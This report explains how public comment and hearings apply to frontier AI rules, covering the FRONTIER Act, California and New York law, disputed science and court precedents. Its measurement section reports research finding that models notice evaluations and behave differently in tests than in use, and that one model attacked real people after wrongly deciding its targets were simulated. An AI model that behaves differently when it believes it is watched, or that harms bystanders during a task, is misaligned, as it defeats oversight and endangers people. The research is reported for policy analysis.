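# Public Comment and Hearings on Frontier AI Rules When the Science Is Disputed

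## How do comment and hearing procedures work, and which frontier AI rules go through them?

Governments use public comment and public hearings to gather outside evidence and arguments before making a binding rule. In the United States, the usual procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may submit written comments, and the agency issues a final rule with its reasons. Agencies have used this procedure for workplace chemicals, air pollution, food labels and car safety, often while scientists still disagreed about the facts. The European Union and other governments have their own consultation procedures, with different duties to reply to comments.

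Lawmakers are now extending these procedures to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Laws in California and New York, and a leading bill in Congress, set a compute threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Experts disagree about how closely that figure tracks danger and about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Officials who write rules for these models therefore have to choose between interpretations of the evidence that competent people dispute. Procedure matters because it determines who can submit evidence to those officials and whether they have to address it.

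### The steps of a US rulemaking

A federal agency can regulate only where Congress has given it the power by statute. A comment that asks for something beyond what the statute's wording allows will fail, however good its data.

Officials then draft a proposal, with supporting studies and, for the more expensive rules, an estimate of costs and benefits. Departments such as Commerce send important drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that has up to 90 days to review them under Executive Order 12866 of 1993. The agency then publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and opens a docket, the public file for the proposal, the studies behind it, the comments and the final decision.

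Anyone may comment, and a developer's lawyers, a university laboratory and a retired engineer all use the same online form. The 1946 Act sets no minimum comment period. The executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases, but agencies often allow 30.

A hearing is usually optional. Most are legislative-type hearings, where people make statements to officials and nobody cross-examines them. The transcript goes into the docket with the written comments. A trial-type hearing has sworn witnesses, cross-examination and a decision based on the hearing record. An agency must hold one for a rule only when another statute requires it, and few statutes do.

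After the comment period closes, officials read the comments and must respond to each significant one, meaning any that raises a point that, if true, could change the rule. They may also revise the proposal, but courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, so that people could have anticipated it when they commented. If a comment persuades an agency to take a quite different approach, the agency generally has to publish a new proposal and open another comment period. That delay is awkward for frontier AI rules because the technology changes every few months.

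The agency publishes the final rule in the *Federal Register* with a long preamble that gives its reasons and its replies to comments. In most cases the rule takes effect at least 30 days later. Anyone the rule injures can then sue. Judges do not normally hear new evidence. They look at the rulemaking record, which is the material the agency had when it decided, and apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, meaning they ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a reasoned explanation. If it did not, the court sends the rule back or strikes it down, and leaves any rewriting to the agency. A study that nobody put into the docket in time will seldom count in court, which is partly why companies and advocacy groups file long technical comments.

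### Consultations with weaker duties

Governments also ask for public views in ways that resemble notice-and-comment rulemaking from outside but carry few of its obligations.

| Procedure | What people respond to | What comes out | Must the government answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rulemaking | A proposed rule | A binding rule | Yes, every significant comment |
| Interim final rule | A rule that the agency has already issued | A binding rule | Not before it takes effect; agencies usually answer if they later issue a final version |
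| Request for information | Questions, with no proposed rule | Nothing directly | No |
| Guidance or policy statement | A draft, if the agency chooses to publish one | A non-binding text | No |
| Legislative-type hearing within a rulemaking | The proposed rule | Testimony in the rulemaking record | Yes, as for written comments |
| Hearing before a committee of Congress | A bill or a topic | Possibly a statute | No |

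The interim final rule relies on an exception in the 1946 Act. An agency can issue a rule first and take comments afterwards if it finds "good cause", meaning that advance comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. By then companies have begun to comply and officials have a published decision to defend, so a commenter with contrary evidence will find it harder to change the rule.

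A request for information comes early in the process, before officials have committed to anything. Commenters have a good chance to influence officials at this stage but can't easily hold them to account, because there is no text to criticise and the agency has no duty to consider the replies. Officials can still add the evidence to the docket of a later proposal, where it becomes part of the record.

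Guidance explains how an agency reads a law or plans to use its powers. It is not binding, but taking comment on it can look much like rulemaking. In 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, invited comments until July 31 on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The FTC says such distortion could deceive consumers and so violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive conduct. It also says in the draft that federal law overrides a state law requiring such distortion, to the extent that the two conflict, and its announcement gives Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had directed the FTC to issue a statement on the subject.

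The Commission voted 2–0 to publish the notice in the *Federal Register* and promised to post the comments online, just as it would for a rule. But the 1946 Act exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment, so the Commission sought comments voluntarily and does not have to respond to them. The statement would not by itself bind a company, and in an enforcement case the Commission would still have to prove a violation of Section 5. Whether a model's answers are "distorted" depends on a baseline of accuracy, but a researcher who submitted measurements showing that the baseline was unsound could not force the Commission to address them. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the comments would help the Commission form a final policy that advances the president's goal of American dominance in AI. Comments could refine a policy with that goal but had little chance of reversing it.

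### The FRONTIER Act's three rulemakings

In December 2026, federal policy on the safety of frontier models rested largely on voluntary arrangements. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that focused on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Under an executive order of June 2, developers may choose to give the government early access to their models. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes. Such arrangements do not have to go through public comment because they put no legal duty on companies.

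The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bring frontier models into notice-and-comment rulemaking. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require every regulation issued under it to follow section 553 of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out the notice-and-comment process. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days of enactment.

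One set of regulations would fix minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which large developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Another set would govern the licensing of independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would assess the very largest developers. The remaining set would provide criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough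 to trigger new duties.

The licensing rules would require the most scientific judgment. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that every element of an applicant's plan, including its benchmarks and methods, is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that phrase as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. To write a workable rule, officials would have to decide how to measure both the benefits and the risk. The bill provides for expert panels on particular risks, but they would advise on granting and revoking licences. Outside expertise on the content of the rules would come mainly through the docket.

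The bill is better read as requiring all three sets of final rules, not just proposed ones, by day 180. It requires the under secretary to "issue" the framework regulations and "prescribe" the others by the deadline, and an agency that has only proposed a regulation has done neither. Those clauses don't use the word "final", and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office refers to "180-day clocks" without specifying proposed or final rules. A separate clause does use the word, delaying changes to the coverage thresholds until 180 days after "publication in final form". But that clause has to name a starting point for the delay, so its wording is weak evidence about what the deadlines require.

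That is very little time. If the White House office used its full 90 days on the draft proposal and another 90 on the draft final rule, the reviews alone would consume the whole period. Suppose that it took 15 days for each. Two calendars would then fit:

| Step | With a 60-day comment period | With a 30-day comment period |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal and its supporting analysis | 60 days | 60 days |
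| White House review of the proposal | 15 days | 15 days |
| Public comment | 60 days | 30 days |
| Read comments, revise the rule, write replies | 30 days | 60 days |
| White House review of the final rule | 15 days | 15 days |
| Total | 180 days | 180 days |

Both calendars are optimistic about what the agency can do. They assume that the under secretary has staff on the day of enactment, even though the post does not yet exist. They also assume that separate teams could run the three rulemakings at the same time, while the same office builds the confidential system for reporting safety incidents, which is due on the same day. Under either calendar, a laboratory that wanted to check whether a proposed benchmark separates dangerous models from safe ones would have one or two months to design, run and write up the test, while a developer that already had the results could simply submit them.

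The under secretary would have some ways to relieve the pressure, each with a drawback. The office could finish late. A late rule is generally still valid, and the usual remedy is a lawsuit asking a judge to order the agency to act. But large developers would have to publish their frameworks one year after enactment whether or not the rules had come out, so each month of delay would take a month from the roughly six that the bill allows them to adapt. Delay would matter less for the duty to hire a verification organisation, which would begin a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take the work. The office could also issue interim final rules under the good-cause exception in section 553, but this is risky because courts have accepted a tight statutory deadline as good cause in some cases and refused in others. Or the office could issue minimal rules on time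 and add detail later. The bill slightly favours this approach for the framework regulations, which the under secretary would have to review at least once a year.

The bill would also let the under secretary raise the 10²⁶ compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. Yet the bill's criteria call for a threshold that covers only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and that accounts for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Even if a commenter proved that models below the threshold had become dangerous, the under secretary could not lower it in response. The review every two years would cover only whether an increase is warranted, and the conclusion and its basis would be posted on the department's website.

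Other bills set shorter deadlines or leave more to the agency. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A 60-day comment period would leave about 30 days for the rest of the rulemaking. The American AI Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for government review of models before release.

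None of these had become law by early December, and the FRONTIER Act was changing. Obernolte had hoped for a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Instead, Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19. It would let more protective state laws stand, whereas the July text bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the fields the bill covers. The full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reported that the revision would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That power would make the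 framework rules more important, because officials would need a standard for judging whether safeguards are adequate. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

### California and New York

Binding frontier AI law already exists at the state level, but almost none of it came from agency rulemaking. Legislatures wrote the definitions and thresholds directly into statute. Journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated further changes with lawmakers, and the amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 brought key definitions into line with California's. Experts can testify or lobby at every stage of such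 a process, but legislators do not have to publish a reply, and courts will not review whether the legislature weighed the experts' evidence, which an agency is required to do.

California has, however, built a yearly review of its definitions into its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California Department of Technology has to assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the meaning of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", the last of which now requires annual revenue above $500 million. The stated aim is for the definitions to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The department must take account of five things:

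- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with an instruction to align with a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the California law;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it;
- how simple that determination is;
- whether outsiders can verify it.

The last three of these favor a numerical threshold over a judgment about danger. A developer can forecast a model's training computation before training begins, and counting operations is simpler than testing for dangerous abilities, although outsiders often have to estimate the total because companies do not routinely publish it. A definition based on what a model can do might follow risk more closely but do badly on early notice and simplicity. The instruction to align with federal law also matters, because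 if Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's threshold and the under secretary later raised it, the evidence in that federal docket would bear directly on California's next review.

The California review resembles a request for information. The department accepted input through an online form, with a field for each definition, and promised to review only what arrived through the form before June 1, 2026. It told contributors that it might publish their responses under their names and asked them to leave out confidential or proprietary information. That precaution is sensible, but a developer's exact training totals and unpublished test results are often confidential or proprietary. The first report to the legislature is due by January 1, 2027, seven months after the form closed, and it can include findings from the second half of 2026 only if the department's staff look for them. The department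 has no duty to answer individual submissions, and the legislature may adopt the recommendations or decline to adopt them.

New York went further and gave a regulator power to make rules. A new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will administer the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), DIGIT may issue regulations to implement the law. These could add reporting or publication requirements, such as information that developers must supply after a critical safety incident. The department has been prominent in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI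 Developers* (2026) suggests that it may seek a similar lead in AI.

So far DIGIT has been setting up its operations. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), though staff elsewhere in the department were already working on the law. The state has since opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1. A compliance guide that the National Law Review published in November takes its deadlines from the statute and departmental guidance, and mentions no proposed regulation. The department's guidance already settles practical details. For example, it directs large developers to file their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models within 30 days of the end of each quarter, while the statute provides for a filing every three months or on another reasonable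 schedule that the office accepts.

Guidance suits a question like a filing date, which depends little on science. New reporting duties that bind developers would need a regulation, which would be subject to New York's administrative procedure law. DIGIT would ordinarily have to publish the proposal in the *State Register*, take comments for 60 days, and issue a written assessment of them explaining why it rejected any significant alternatives.

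## Which scientific questions about frontier AI are disputed?

An agency that proposes a regulation for frontier models will receive comments that disagree about what a test result means, what models will be able to do in a few years, which measurable quantity should decide whom the rule covers, and how much risk the public should bear. More research would help with some of these disagreements far more than with others, so the term "scientific uncertainty" does not describe them all equally well. Each also calls for a different sort of comment.

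### Measurement: do safety tests show how a model behaves in use?

Testers put a model in constructed situations and record what it does. The results help a regulator only if the model would act in much the same way with real users. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that harder to assume. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. AISI found that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

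The worry is that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. The 96% figure doesn't show this, because it counts how often the possibility of a test came up, not whether the model acted differently as a result. Anthropic's audit of the same model provides more direct evidence. In 43% of transcripts, reviewers who examined the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, a gap that cheema (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An official could not tell from these percentages whether to adjust the model's safety scores up or down.

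OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, the opposite of what was expected. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which also reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

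The models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly inferred that the test concerned respect for warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it inferred that the test concerned resistance to malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. In an experiment to check the cause, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right objective substantially raised success rates and naming the wrong one substantially lowered them. The post *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes something similar in Google's Gemini, which sometimes misbehaved more when it thought a scenario was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

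AISI's researchers advise against discounting bad behaviour in tests, with good reason. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage, so its belief that it was being tested does little to excuse its behaviour.

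The dispute is over how far to trust a test score, and for what purpose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so a test can rank models correctly even when its estimate of how often they misbehave is wrong. That would be good enough for a rule requiring each new model to match its predecessor, but not for one that set a maximum failure rate. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has a broader objection. Developers argue that their assessments would probably have caught serious misalignment, but Redwood replies that the evidence for this is weak, including evidence from exercises in which investigators search a model for a flaw that colleagues have planted.

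Commenters can help most here by reporting how often the same behaviour occurs in tests and in use, and explaining how they matched the two. The matching in the OpenAI study was approximate and the study covered only six models, so figures from a second developer would help a good deal. An outside laboratory usually has no access to users' records, but it can repeat the experiment of varying what a model is told about the objective.

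### Prediction: how fast will capabilities grow?

Forecasts of AI progress mainly affect the timing of a rule. If models change slowly, officials can write a detailed benchmark and leave it unchanged for years, but if progress is fast, they have more reason to review it often and set a wide safety margin.

In one of its regular surveys, held between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events) about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert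 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, while the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 50% gives, very roughly, a 40% chance by 2050.

Anthropic's staff expect faster change from AI than the US public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the staff poll had 1,334 respondents and the public poll 10,980, both in August, and that a second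 public survey in September put the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery at 44%.

The panel and the staff differ partly because they were asked different questions. A system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be worse at accounting than a good accountant, so someone could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and the panel's milestone in 2050. Many of Anthropic's employees also work with software, where AI is already strong. But I doubt that the wording explains the whole gap. The staff use frontier models every day, which gives them information that outsiders lack, but they also chose to work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress. A regulator can't tell from the survey how much each of these contributes to their confidence.

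One of the panel's short-range forecasts can already be compared with some evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. More than four-fifths of the growth that experts expected by December had occurred within three weeks. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's forecasts tend to underestimate the pace of progress, though a single benchmark in a single field doesn't refute its date of 2050.

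Asking more experts would not remove the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, reports that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An agency that relied on one expert would miss about half of the variation, even if that expert fully reported their own uncertainty.

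Commenters can contribute forecasts here, and these are more useful to officials when they state a probability, a date and a test for being right. Officials can check a forecast that there is a 70% chance some model will complete day-long software tasks within a year, whereas "capabilities will advance rapidly" doesn't help anyone draft a rule. Officials could use the FRONTIER Act's annual review of the framework regulations to score commenters' one-year forecasts before relying on their longer ones.

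### The choice of proxy: what does 10²⁶ operations stand for?

Nobody can observe how dangerous a model is before its developer has trained it, so legislators use training computation as a proxy for danger. The definition published by the California Department of Technology counts the integer or floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an earlier model. The FRONTIER Act would count the original run and any later substantial modification, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

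An engineer can estimate the total in two ways. One starts from the model's design. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or part of a word in the training data), provided that the model uses all its parameters each time:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold. The total can also be estimated from the hardware. If each of 100,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, together they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. An auditor with access to the company's records can check one estimate against the other.

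The threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

The case against the threshold starts from algorithmic progress. Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that better algorithms divide the requirement by *r* every year. After *t* years it takes 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of *r* that range from 3 to 60, which is an enormous spread for a rule to accommodate:

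| Years from now | Operations needed if *r* = 3 | Operations needed if *r* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The requirement falls to a tenth in about two years at the slow rate and in about seven months at the fast rate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds the qualification that researchers also need computation to develop better algorithms. Companies with the most chips may therefore find many of the savings first, although others can adopt a method once it is public.

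Whether the threshold should then go up or down depends on its purpose. *The Closing Window* proposes lowering it when dangerous models can be trained with less computation, so that it still catches every model above a fixed level of danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes raising it over time to cover only a small number of systems at the frontier. Two commenters could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still ask for opposite amendments. The FRONTIER Act, which would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, suits the second aim much better than the first.

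Distillation also weakens the link between training computation and capability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling a model's capabilities from the original training run. California's definition does not mention computation spent on a separate "teacher" model, so a distilled model could fall well below the threshold even if its teacher was above it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

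A developer can also use more computation when somebody uses the model (inference), by having it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ with heavy use of inference. This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference, because returns level off until researchers find ways past each plateau.

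Several repairs are on offer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* floats a two-level rule that would keep the 10²⁶ line and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training equips them to benefit from heavy inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes an index:

capability index = *a* × log(training computation) + *b* × log(inference computation)

If the formula gave training and inference equal weight, a hundredfold increase in inference would make up for a hundredfold cut in training. Someone would have to estimate the weights, which probably differ between writing code and designing a virus. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers having cloud companies count all computation, but acknowledges that this would be more intrusive because it would require learning something about what customers were doing. A rule that counts inference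 also can't give early notice, one of the criteria in California's yearly review, because nobody knows before a model's release how much computation its users will run.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only selects who has to be examined, and that the examination measures danger. The FRONTIER Act partly works this way. It adds financial tests for its heavier duties. A "large" developer must have revenue above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development, while a "very large" one must have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion. This reply fairly answers the complaint that the threshold is a crude measure of risk, but a dangerous model below the threshold still wouldn't be examined.

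Officials lack a better method than the 10²⁶ threshold, and a comment that only shows the threshold is imperfect gives them little to adopt. A commenter could propose an alternative with evidence that it works, by listing existing models with their estimated computation and their results on tests of dangerous abilities, then counting how many dangerous models each candidate rule would miss and how many harmless ones it would catch.

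### Value: how much risk is acceptable?

The FRONTIER Act's standard for acceptable mitigation, that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, looks like a calculation. In its simplest form, which the bill does not prescribe, the test would be:

*B* > *p* × *L*

Here *B* is the yearly benefit, *p* the yearly chance of a catastrophe and *L* the loss if it happens. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year. If the catastrophe is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the model passes as long as *p* is below 0.2%. If it is an incident that causes $1 billion in damage, the minimum for property damage in the bill's definition, the model passes even if the incident is certain to happen every year. Few people would accept the second result, even though the arithmetic is correct.

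Officials would have to make choices that experiments could not settle. They would need to decide whether a thousand deaths in one incident are worse than a thousand separate deaths, whether it matters that users and shareholders receive most of the benefit while strangers bear much of the risk, and whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that a safer model could not provide. The size of the benefits is also disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public.

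On these matters commenters contribute preferences, ideally with reasons, and a nurse's preference is as relevant as a computer scientist's. The statute would limit which preferences the under secretary could act on. The under secretary could not adopt the argument that no company should impose any catastrophic risk for profit, because Congress would already have chosen to weigh risks against benefits. An argument for giving extra weight to mass deaths would have a better chance, since the bill's wording seems to allow it.

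### Weinberg's trans-science

The probability *p* poses a separate problem because, although it is a matter of fact, no practical study could measure it directly. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, discussed such problems in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He called a question "trans-scientific" if it can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer it. One of his examples was whether a radiation dose of 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. A direct experiment to establish this at the usual 95% confidence level would need about 8 billion mice. To measure the chance of a very rare reactor accident, he wrote, engineers would have to build 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years.

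To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a frontier model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 0.2% a year, officials would need about 1,500 model-years without a catastrophe, all from similarly dangerous models in similar use. Developers replace their models within months, so estimates of this chance must come from indirect evidence, such as tests, near misses and expert judgement about how a disaster might unfold, each of which relies on assumptions that other experts can reasonably reject.

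Weinberg also counted questions of value as trans-scientific, along with some questions about human behaviour, which he thought was too variable for the kind of prediction physicists make. By his standard, much of the argument over compute thresholds is ordinary science, because researchers can measure how closely computation tracks ability. The argument over evaluation awareness is also ordinary science, at least for now. But OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. If models came to recognise every test that anyone could practically build, the only direct evidence of how they behave in use would come after their release.

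Alvin Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to tell the public clearly where science ends and where "trans-science" begins, meaning questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. Commenters can do the same by saying which of their claims rest on measurements, which on assumptions and which on a view of what people should tolerate. When a developer writes that its tests show the remaining risk is "acceptable", it is combining a failure rate with a preference about how much risk to accept, and officials should ask for the rate separately.

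## What must an agency do with contested evidence in comments?

A US agency that receives contradictory studies must disclose the studies behind its proposal, answer significant objections, and explain how the evidence led to the rule. It does not have to prove which side is right. Little of this is in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires notice, a chance to comment and a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Judges worked out the rest, mostly in 1970s disputes over pollution and food, by asking what they would need to see to review a rule.

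### Disclosing the studies

The duty to disclose technical data comes from a case about dust from cement kilns. In December 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a final rule limiting dust from new kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. The agency relied partly on tests at existing plants, but its proposal only summarized the results and omitted the location and method of the one successful test on a dry-process kiln. Manufacturers didn't get those details until April 1972. One of them passed the data to Ralph Striker, an engineer who designed emission controls. The EPA had reported 0.202 pounds per ton for one test run, but Striker calculated about 0.404. If he was right, the run exceeded the limit that the EPA had used it to support.

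The case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. The court first sent the matter back so that the EPA could consider the criticism, but the EPA added Striker's analysis to the file without replying. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the judges found a "critical defect" in both the late disclosure and the EPA's failure to reply, and sent the matter back again. They recognised that Congress had allowed only 90 days between proposal and final rule. They wrote that an agency that can't publish everything at the start should release important data as it becomes available and take comments on it, even after issuing the rule. Officials working to the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline could expect similar latitude, but they would still have to release the data.

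Some lawyers think the court invented this duty. The 1946 Act does not mention studies, and in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court barred judges from adding procedures to those in the statute. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, questioned the duty's legal basis in 2008 as a D.C. Circuit judge. But lower courts have kept applying it, and an agency that withheld its tests today would risk having the whole rule struck down.

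### Answering comments: the smoked whitefish case

Agencies must also respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). In *United States of America v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp.* (1977), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against an agency that had neglected both duties.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to prevent botulism from smoked fish, which had caused several cases in 1960 and 1963. In October 1969 it proposed that processors heat every fish to at least 180°F for 30 minutes, with a salt content of 3.5%. The final rule, about a year later, also allowed 150°F with 5% salt. A trade group had suggested that option as a stopgap while researchers worked out a safe process for each species, but the FDA made it permanent and applied the same requirements to nearly all species.

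Nova Scotia Food Products, which smoked whitefish, had told the FDA that the heat the rule required would completely destroy some kinds of fish. Its trade association added that the FDA had no sound evidence for the varieties the rule would cover. The Bureau of Commercial Fisheries, another federal agency, also wanted separate requirements for each species and suggested that nitrite and salt could make lower temperatures safe. The FDA had already accepted that solution for chub, a similar fish. The FDA conceded in reply that nobody had established adequate temperatures for each species, but it called its requirements the safest then known and declined to delay them. It did not address nitrite or whether anyone could sell whitefish cooked this way.

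The company did not comply, and the government sued in 1976. The FDA's scientific material came out only after that. The agency had never compiled a record, so its lawyers assembled one from old files and officials' memories. The company wanted to show that the FDA had relied on experiments in which researchers injected ground fish with millions of bacterial spores, far more than fish carry in nature. The trial judge excluded this evidence because it was not in the rulemaking record. The company had not known about the experiments when it submitted its comments, so the ruling left it with no chance to criticise them.

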